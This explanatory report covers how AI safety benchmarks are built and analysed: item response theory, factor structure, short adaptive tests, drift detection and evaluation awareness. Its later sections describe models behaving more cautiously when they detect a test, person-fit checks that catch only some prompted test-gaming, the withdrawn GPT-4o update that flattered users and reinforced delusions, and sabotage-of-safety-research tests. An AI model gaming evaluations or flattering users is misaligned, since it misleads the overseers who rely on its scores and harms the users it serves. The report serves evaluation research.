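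A wrong key can also raise the score of a model that has learned it. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on tests of this kind, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The test items may have been in its training data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data are not public.

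Land and Bikel's method also assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right, which is less certain for safety than for mathematics. If most developers train their models to refuse the same harmless request, the strongest models will all disagree with an answer key that correctly prefers the helpful answer. They therefore treat the flagged items as ones for people to review, not as corrections to the key.

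## Statistical studies of what safety benchmarks have in common

An evaluator with eight safety benchmarks has to decide whether to average their scores, even if every response was judged correctly. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that ten weak tests will combine into a reliable one, but it applies only if all ten measure the same trait. Researchers can check this by giving the same tests to many models and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

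### Easy items, hard items and saturated benchmarks

Most of these studies use item response theory, the family of models with which Land and Bikel found errors in answer keys. The usual version, the two-parameter logistic model or 2PL, is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and P is the chance that an AI model responds safely to an item. This is Land and Bikel's formula with c set to 0 and d to 1, so b is again the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, while the ability θ is now the AI model's level on the trait behind the test. An AI model whose θ equals b responds safely half the time.

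Suppose an easy item is a blunt request for a scam message, with a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1. A hard item sets the same request inside a long scene from a novel, with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. The table shows the chance of a safe response.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Model with θ = 2 | 98% | 88% |

Both models usually pass the easy item, so it helps little in telling which is safer, while the hard item separates them clearly. Statisticians measure this with an item's information, a²P(1 − P). The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model at θ = 1, one hard item gives about as much information as 22 easy ones, but for a very lax model at θ = −2, one easy item gives about as much as 25 hard ones.

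A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. HELM Safety has four datasets that could measure whether models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found that three of them are saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94% across 81 models.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, argue that the 2PL can still tell models apart near the ceiling. On a set of 1,000 items from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated θ ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the θ scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% on 1,000 items mean 43 failures and one failure, which is a clear difference even without the 2PL. Models with one and three failures are too close to rank by either score or θ. A saturated test can still be worth running, because a new model that fails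 it has a serious fault.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a search for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could have produced the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

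Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.7, and so do tests C and D. If a single factor explained both correlations, all four tests would need loadings of at least 0.7, so A and C would have to correlate at 0.49 or more. If A and C don't correlate at all, the analyst needs two factors.

Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which tests have high loadings on each one. They can choose badly, as Allport thought Hartshorne and May did when they treated lying and stealing as one trait.

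### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected one response per item from up to 192 AI models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to each benchmark to estimate each AI model's ability on it. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 AI models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

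| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlate with abilities on these two benchmarks at −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful.

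The other two labels are more doubtful. Do-Not-Answer is a list of requests that a model should refuse, which makes it an odd measure of truthfulness, and AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests with little context. The three groups also coincide with three ways of scoring. If a search for fixed phrases misses polite evasions, a model that evades politely will lose marks on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the two will correlate for that reason alone. Rescoring all the responses with the same panel of judges would show how much of the structure comes from the scoring.

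The number of factors is also uncertain. Some statistical criteria favour three and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't settle which is right. Both their analysis of the eight abilities and a separate analysis of the individual items reject a single factor.

### Equal averages with opposite faults

The negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is a problem for any average that includes both. Here are two invented models:

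| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Model B | 62% | 98% | 80% |

Model A refuses more than a third of innocent questions, and model B helps with more than a third of harmful requests. If the evaluator adds another benchmark of harmful requests and gets the same results on it, A's average rises to 86% and B's falls to 74%, although neither model has changed. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests needless refusal, so a plain average of the eight would favour models like A.

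Averaging can also hide most of the difference between models. If two scores have the same spread and correlate at −0.7, their average has only 15% of the variance of either one. If some of ten tests tend to score a model high when others score it low, the average of all ten may therefore be less useful than the score from one test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores makes the average far more coherent. With 25 well-chosen items, they could then reproduce the average's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 without the reversal. But the reversed score credits a model for refusing harmless requests. Although it measures strictness well, a buyer may not want a stricter model.

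A sum can be useful without measuring a single trait, just as a household's total weekly spending is useful even though it combines bread and petrol. A bank could decide that one unsafe response costs it as much as 50 needless refusals. A would then cost the bank much less than B if it received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but B would cost about a tenth as much as A if it received a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one. Buyers can do this calculation from a profile, which gives a separate score for each kind of behaviour, but not from a published average of 80%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

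### Several kinds of request in one benchmark

A single benchmark can mix behaviours too. HarmBench is the only refusal dataset in HELM Safety that isn't saturated, with an average pass rate of 67%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

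| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, 3PL | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three named factors, 2PL | 0.258 | 77% |

The three-parameter logistic (3PL) model gives each item a minimum probability of being passed, so even the least safe AI model passes it some of the time. The three named factors are direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

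The 2PL's figure of 0.470 makes the case for several factors look stronger than it is. An even simpler one-dimensional model, which gives every item the same discrimination, reached 0.330. The 2PL includes that model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, yet the published figures imply that it fits much worse. The most likely explanation is that the fitting procedure went wrong. A fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which still favours three factors in all five random splits.

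Copyright accounts for much of the gap. Direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but requests for copyrighted text correlate at only 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The researchers suggest that whether a model recites a song depends mostly on whether it memorized the song, not on whether it recognizes harm. Larsen's repeated runs also suggest that copyright requests behave differently, since most of the requests on which Llama's verdict kept changing were for copyrighted text.

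Mixing behaviours can also create false differences between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, the groups differed on only one. Models with the same overall ability may do well on different kinds of request. Real differences between the developers are still possible, because the separate abilities are estimated from the same items and matching on them can hide such differences. The groups are also small, with 21 and 11 models.

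Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) also found that the copyright items did not fit the pattern of the others, in an analysis of 100 models on ten safety benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks. The method recovered those two dimensions without using labels for which benchmark was which. But BBQ, the bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may mean confusion instead of prejudice. WMDP, which counts ignorance of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as safe, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning.

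*Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis, warns about benchmarks like BBQ. It argues that if a popular safety score rises with general capability, developers will be under pressure to raise it simply by making their models more capable. A factor analysis can reveal such a link only if it includes tests of capability, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions.

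### Evidence for a single factor

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They gave 61 model configurations 3,150 prompts covering 18 kinds of harm in ten languages, and ran each prompt ten times. The strongest dimension in the results was 7.4 times as strong as the next one, and models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3, and they called that result borderline.

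This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because all the prompts asked for something harmful. The analysis therefore couldn't detect a conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, or a separate factor for truthfulness. The HarmBench results are similar, with correlations between topics other than copyright mostly from 0.65 to 0.85. So a model's record on fraud gives some indication of its record on weapons, but little indication of whether it answers harmless questions or tells the truth.

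The 61 configurations also come from only 16 underlying models at different sampling settings. Sixteen are versions of Grok, whose failure rates reached 28%, while no other family exceeded 12%. The one strong dimension may therefore be partly a contrast between Grok and the other models.

### Agent benchmarks and small groups of models

Benchmarks for agents have less in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on three of them. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work, InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it works with, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The three benchmarks ranked the models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records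 in R-Judge. AgentHarm gives a higher safety score when an agent completes less of a harmful task, so a small model may look safe because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks.

R-Judge's main score is also flawed because it gives 0.690 to a program that always answers "unsafe". Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Correlating such a score with other benchmarks could mislead an evaluator about what the models have in common.

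Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and recognizing harmless records across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

When two tests are unrelated, the standard error of the rank correlation between them is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.09 for 134. It is 0.35 for the nine models in DecepEval, so its correlations between different kinds of deception could easily have come out quite differently. These figures assume that the models are unrelated, but 36 of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study are from the Qwen family.

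### Ten items in place of hundreds

If many items measure nearly the same thing, an evaluator may not need them all. An adaptive test starts with a guess at a model's θ and gives the model the item that is most informative at that level. After each response, the software updates the estimate and chooses the next item to match it, so requests get harder after a refusal and easier after compliance.

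Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptively chosen items, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items gave. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors. For refusal strictness, the typical error was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For contextual harm, the selected items did barely better than random ones (0.065 versus 0.067).

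Most of the saving comes from using fewer items rather than from choosing them adaptively. With 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues got similarly mixed results on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, which the adaptive method had not reached with 3,000.

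Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests help most when a few items separate models much more sharply than the rest, though their results fit this only loosely. Their one-dimensional model assumes that safety is a single trait, and they acknowledge that it may not be.

A short test can have a high rank correlation and still put every model in the wrong place. Each short test was checked on ten models at a time, and the correlation would still be 0.94 if every model in a list of ten swapped places with its neighbour. A good ranking also doesn't show whether a model meets a limit. For example, a bank with a 5% limit can't rely on a short test whose typical error is nearly 5 percentage points.

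### What a short test leaves out

A short test estimates the score on the full benchmark, so it can't cover anything the full benchmark doesn't. If HarmBench has no requests in Portuguese and no conversations longer than one message, ten items from it won't show how a model handles either. In NIST's terms, the ten items estimate accuracy on a fixed benchmark, not on all similar requests.

A short test may even cover less, because the selection discards items that every earlier model passed. Those items can't help to rank the earlier models, but they may reveal a new kind of failure. Suppose 150 of 400 items are so easy that no model has ever failed them, and a developer's latest training run accidentally makes its model fail 20 of the 150. The full benchmark would show those 20 failures, but an adaptive test that never uses the 150 easy items would miss them.

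Short tests also depend on the new model resembling the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) found this dependence in all 11 methods it compared for predicting full scores on 19 benchmarks. The methods did markedly worse on models stronger than those used for fitting, and few then beat a simple average of randomly chosen items. Short tests are therefore least reliable for developers who want to save money on testing their newest model. Ai2 found that 10% of the questions usually gave nearly the same results as the full set, but warns that someone could deliberately use the same item statistics to remove the most revealing questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

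Choosing items well does not reduce the other sources of error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at temperature 0, in one wording, and scored it with the benchmark's own judge. When they later collected new responses from the same services, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer but 25% in TruthfulQA. If judges and wordings give the full score a standard error of 4 points, and the short test adds an independent error of 4.7 points, the total standard error is about 6.2 points.

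Collecting only one response per item can also distort the search for factors. Zhang and colleagues simulated results in which one factor underlay every response. The strongest dimension explained only 24% of the variance with one response per item, because chance had flipped so many results, but 73% with ten. Analyses of single responses to individual items may therefore understate how much the items have in common. This problem affects Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main analysis less, because each of their abilities summarizes hundreds of items and much of the chance variation averages out.

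When a benchmark is shortened, the best use of the freed test runs is probably to vary the remaining items. An evaluator who cuts a benchmark from 400 items to 50 could give each item in four wordings and run each wording twice, and still collect 400 responses. She would need to recheck the item statistics, because a new wording or a stricter judge can change an item's difficulty. She should also run the full benchmark occasionally, in case a model has started to fail the omitted items.

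### Checking for odd patterns of responses

Item response theory also gives the probability of each pattern of results, which can reveal an unusual pattern behind an ordinary score. In the example of the two scam requests, a model with θ = 0 has a 78% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1.4% chance of passing only the hard one, although both patterns give a score of one out of two. A person-fit statistic combines such unexpected results over a whole test. Examiners use it to look for people who cheated or answered carelessly.

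Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models prompted to behave unusually well. The prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some items. They set the alarm so that 10% of ordinary models would also trigger it. It detected 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered the caution. It detected only 35% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious on every item, because the responses mostly looked like those of a stricter model. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier record of it detected 84% of these runs.

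The false alarms would be a problem in routine use. If two models in a hundred behaved deceptively and the test caught 90% of them, only about one alarm in six would be correct. An odd pattern can also have an innocent cause, such as a developer's unusually strict policy on song lyrics, so an alarm is a reason to look at the responses but doesn't prove that a model is hiding something.

The experiments also covered only models that followed an instruction in a prompt, with about 30 runs for each kind of behaviour. A model that recognized a test by itself, or had learned in training to evade checks, might produce a much more believable pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say such models would probably be harder to catch. A normal person-fit result is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves the same way outside the test.

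## Repeated testing over time

Short tests are practical to repeat every week. This is useful because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so a customer who relies on a safety score from the spring may be using a different system by autumn. But scores can also change when the system has stayed the same, so an evaluator who sees a difference between two dates has to work out what caused it.

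### Four possible causes

The most obvious cause is a change in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers retrain their models to fix faults or add skills, and businesses fine-tune them by training them further on their own examples.

The software around the weights can also change. A host may move the model to other hardware, store its numbers at lower precision, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. These differences were no longer clear after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position on the question.

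If the judge is a commercial language model, its developer may update or retire it. If the new judge is stricter, every model tested will look less safe.

Finally, once the test's items are published, they can end up in training data. The score may then improve even though users are no safer.

### Separating the causes

The evaluator can prepare for this on the first test date. She saves every response and keeps a copy of an open model on her own computer as a fixed reference. She also keeps some test items unpublished so that she can reuse them unchanged on later dates. Examiners call these repeated items anchors and use them to compare pupils who sat different versions of an exam. The table shows what she should see on the second date if only one thing has changed.

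| What changed | Saved responses, judged again | Frozen model, tested again | Deployed model, published items | Deployed model, unpublished items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Different score | Different score | Different score | Different score |
| The deployed model or its software | Same | Same | Different score | Different score |
| Training data now include the published items | Same | Same | Better score | Same |

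The frozen model also shows whether the two sets of items are equally hard. Suppose it fails on 10% of the published requests and 14% of the unpublished ones, while the deployed model fails on 4% and 13%. The deployed model is six points better on the requests it could have seen in training and only one point better on the others, so most of its advantage probably comes from familiarity. (Sending an item to a hosted model reveals it to the host, so she needs some new items each time.)

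The second row of the table covers two causes because an outsider usually can't tell them apart. She can show that a closed model's behaviour changed, but has to ask the company why. If the model is open, she can run the original weights herself and compare the results.

Using the same judge on both dates is worth some effort, because a judge that is always too strict will be too strict both times. Kaplan argues that such biases cancel when the question is whether behaviour has changed. In Kaplan's comparisons, randomness in the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise and randomness in the models for most of the rest, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

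The cancellation isn't perfect. If a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a rise in the true failure rate from 5% to 9% will be measured as a rise from 9.3% to 12.7%. Both measured rates are too high, but the measured rise of 3.4 percentage points is close to the true rise of 4. A bias that depends on style can distort the comparison more. If the judge prefers wordy refusals and an update makes refusals shorter, the model will seem to have become less safe. Kaplan also points out that a judge can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

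### How large a change has to be

Suppose a model fails on about 10% of harmful requests and the evaluator tests it with 400 requests on each of two dates, choosing new requests each time. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points

In a 95% test, the threshold for a significant change is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, or about 4.2 points here. A rise from 10% to 13% could easily be chance, while a rise to 15% probably isn't.

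The rule protects her from false alarms but is much worse at detecting real changes. If the true failure rate rises by exactly 4.2 points, the measured rise will exceed the limit only about half the time. For her to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the change must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or 5.9 points here. Kaplan calls this the minimum detectable drift and notes that halving it takes four times as many questions. Detecting changes in rare failures requires large samples. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

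Using the same requests on both dates makes changes much easier to detect, because unusually hard or easy requests then affect both scores equally. In the invented 400-request test with one judge, the standard error was 4 points, but it was only 1.2 points with the requests, wording and judge all fixed. If she repeats the identical test, she can detect a change of about 3.4 points on those requests, although her estimate of the level still has a standard error of 4 points.

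Comparing each week's result with the original at the 95% level will produce, on average, between two and three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. These may come in clusters, since an unusually lucky first result makes every later one look worse. A tester can repeat the test after an alarm and act only if the change is still there.

### Sixteen endpoints tested twice

To tell whether a service has changed, an evaluator needs to know how much its responses vary when it hasn't. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this variation by collecting responses again from 16 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach hosted models), using 500 selected items for each. Verdicts changed more often on TruthfulQA (a median of 25%) than on Do-Not-Answer (2.8%), partly because TruthfulQA's scorer compares responses with reference answers, so a small rewording can change the verdict.

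Such flips largely cancel out in the overall score, as they do when the wording changes. An evaluator who knows how often results on the same item normally differ can therefore detect a change more easily by comparing individual items than by comparing scores.

One endpoint's responses to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items were scored differently from its responses two months earlier. Repeated sampling had given this endpoint a normal disagreement rate of only 2.0%, presumably because it was much steadier than most, so the change was notable even though the median was 25%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the endpoint's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. They can't tell whether the company replaced the weights or altered how it served them. With this scorer, a change in a third of the verdicts also doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the answers became less truthful.

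They also matched each endpoint's responses against stored responses from many models. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two entries in the catalogue differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either differed from itself, so they were probably the same model under two names.

A shorter check compares ability estimates from 40 items per benchmark. It could tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. But most of those pairs were not closely related, whereas an update usually replaces a model with a closely related one. Of the 41 pairs the check could not tell apart, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company.

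### Tracking commercial models

The best-known early case is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 100 sensitive questions, the share that GPT-4 answered directly fell clearly, from 21% to 5%. GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%, which is a borderline change with so few questions. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between runs of the same version on 2.8% of questions for one version and 7.0% for the other, but differed between versions on 27%, so chance explained little of the difference between versions.

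Critics objected that the study mistook changes in format for changes in ability, and its own data partly support them. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. It had also mostly stopped writing out its working, although the prompt asked for it. A drop in a score therefore doesn't show that a model has lost a skill, although Chen and colleagues do describe worse instruction-following as a common factor, and a customer whose software stopped working had a real problem.

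In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested safety-related behaviour by having a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. They ran the test twice, two months apart, on the endpoint that OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT-5's chat model, and reported "a complete reversal in behavior". The model playing the user was also hosted and could have changed between the two tests, but this seems unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

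They also found that a model can behave differently through the API than in the chat window on the same date. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An evaluator who tests in the chat window in March and through the API in June could therefore find a large difference even if the model had not changed.

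In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and Metaxa (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to track refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. They applied it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation service and DeepSeek, and report that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

### What fine-tuning does to a safety score

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves know what they changed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers with the safety-related ones removed. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench.

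Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. When the researchers tested each model five times, its scores also generally varied more after fine-tuning. Some of this increase is expected, because the scores of a model that refuses nearly everything can't vary much. One fine-tuned model refused to insult Asian students on one run and wrote a racist attack on them on another.

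They then repeated the training five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings produced one model that fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another that fulfilled 82%. Random variation in the responses alone would typically produce a range of less than five percentage points across five models, so randomness in the training probably caused some of the difference. A company that retrains its model should therefore test the result even if the data and settings are unchanged.

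Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the fine-tuned model was safer on average than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, and the service's log shows a check against OpenAI's usage policies.

Kaplan shows how a retest can miss a large change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The test measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more resources or access than its task needed. The table shows how many points lower this rate was than for a version trained only on correct advice.

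| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, but it did 30 points worse with reasoning off. An evaluator who retests only the default setting would pass this model, and an operator who later switches off reasoning to save money would get the worse behaviour. The evaluator should test both settings on each date.

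An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, the overall score of the model trained only on harmful answers fell by 2.6 points across seven kinds of behaviour, which is within the noise, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan tested only two small open models and no updates by commercial providers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much an ordinary update changes a leading model.

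### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

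The update generally did well on automated tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

Running the same tests more often would not have helped, because they did not cover the behaviour that had changed. The user trial was also biased in the same way as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped to make the model more agreeable. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a model that has learned to please users will do well when users rate it. OpenAI had also tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial,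 but it believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. Within a week, users had used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT on Wednesday 23 April and again on Wednesday 30 April would have tested the old model both times and found no change.

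### How long to trust a result

A safety estimate applies to the version and settings that the evaluator tested. After an update, it is only a first guess until she tests again, and its accuracy depends on how much updates usually change the failure rate. Suppose past updates have typically raised or lowered the rate by 3 percentage points. An estimate with a standard error of 1.5 points then has an uncertainty of √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.4 points, after one update, and 6.2 points after four independent updates. If she retests after the first update with the same precision, the old result should get only about a sixth of the weight in a combined estimate.

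To catch unannounced changes, she could send the same 50 anchor items every day and compare the verdicts with saved ones. If 2.8% normally differ, she should expect one or two differences a day. Six or more would occur by chance only about once a year, so she could run the full test whenever that happened. An update that changed a fifth of the verdicts would reach this threshold about 95% of the time. The daily check would probably miss a change that affected only rare requests or long conversations.

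There is little evidence on how much commercial updates typically change a failure rate, so the 3 points in the example could be much too high or too low. Updates that developers consider small may not be safer to leave untested. OpenAI didn't announce its April update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

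## Comparisons of test behaviour with behaviour in use

An evaluator can retest a model after every update and still be wrong about how it responds to users. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 4% of real users' harmful requests but to only 1% of the same kinds of request in a test, because it detects tests and responds more cautiously in them. The table shows typical test results as the evaluator adds independent runs.

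| Runs | Unsafe responses | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.94% to 1.06% |

The first interval contains the true rate of 4% only because it is so wide, and the others exclude it. If the bank's limit was 2%, she would grow steadily more confident in a model that fails twice as often as the bank allows. New requests, wordings and judges would not help if the model recognised every time that it was being tested, because averaging removes only errors that differ between measurements.

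Tests can also exaggerate risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, distorts a score only if the model also behaves differently as a result. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test items, fails on a share t of those, and fails on a share u of the rest. The measured failure rate is

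(1 − r) u + r t

If the model recognises 75% of the items and never fails on them, but fails on 4% of the others, the measured rate is 0.25 × 4%, or 1%. If it fails on 4% of each group, the measured rate is 4% however many items it recognises.

Some evidence suggests that many models change their behaviour little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues on the compliance gap, the difference in how often a model complies when it has reason to think someone is observing it and when it does not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. But a gap of just under one percentage point could still matter a great deal to an evaluator measuring a failure rate of 0.5%.

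### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did this better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). Newer models seem to be better at a related task, telling real usage data from synthetic copies. In UK AISI results included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Opus 5 was right in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

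A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. UK AISI also tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs and in 2.8% of runs that started from a record in which the sabotage had already begun. Comparing two transcripts side by side is also easier than noticing something odd about one.

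To count how often a model mentions being tested, researchers read the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a period of o3's capability training, before any safety training. During this period, the share of runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

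In one test, a model fills in a private survey about the powers it wants and then has to give a copy to a safety board. The model reasoned more and more about hidden checks as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began.

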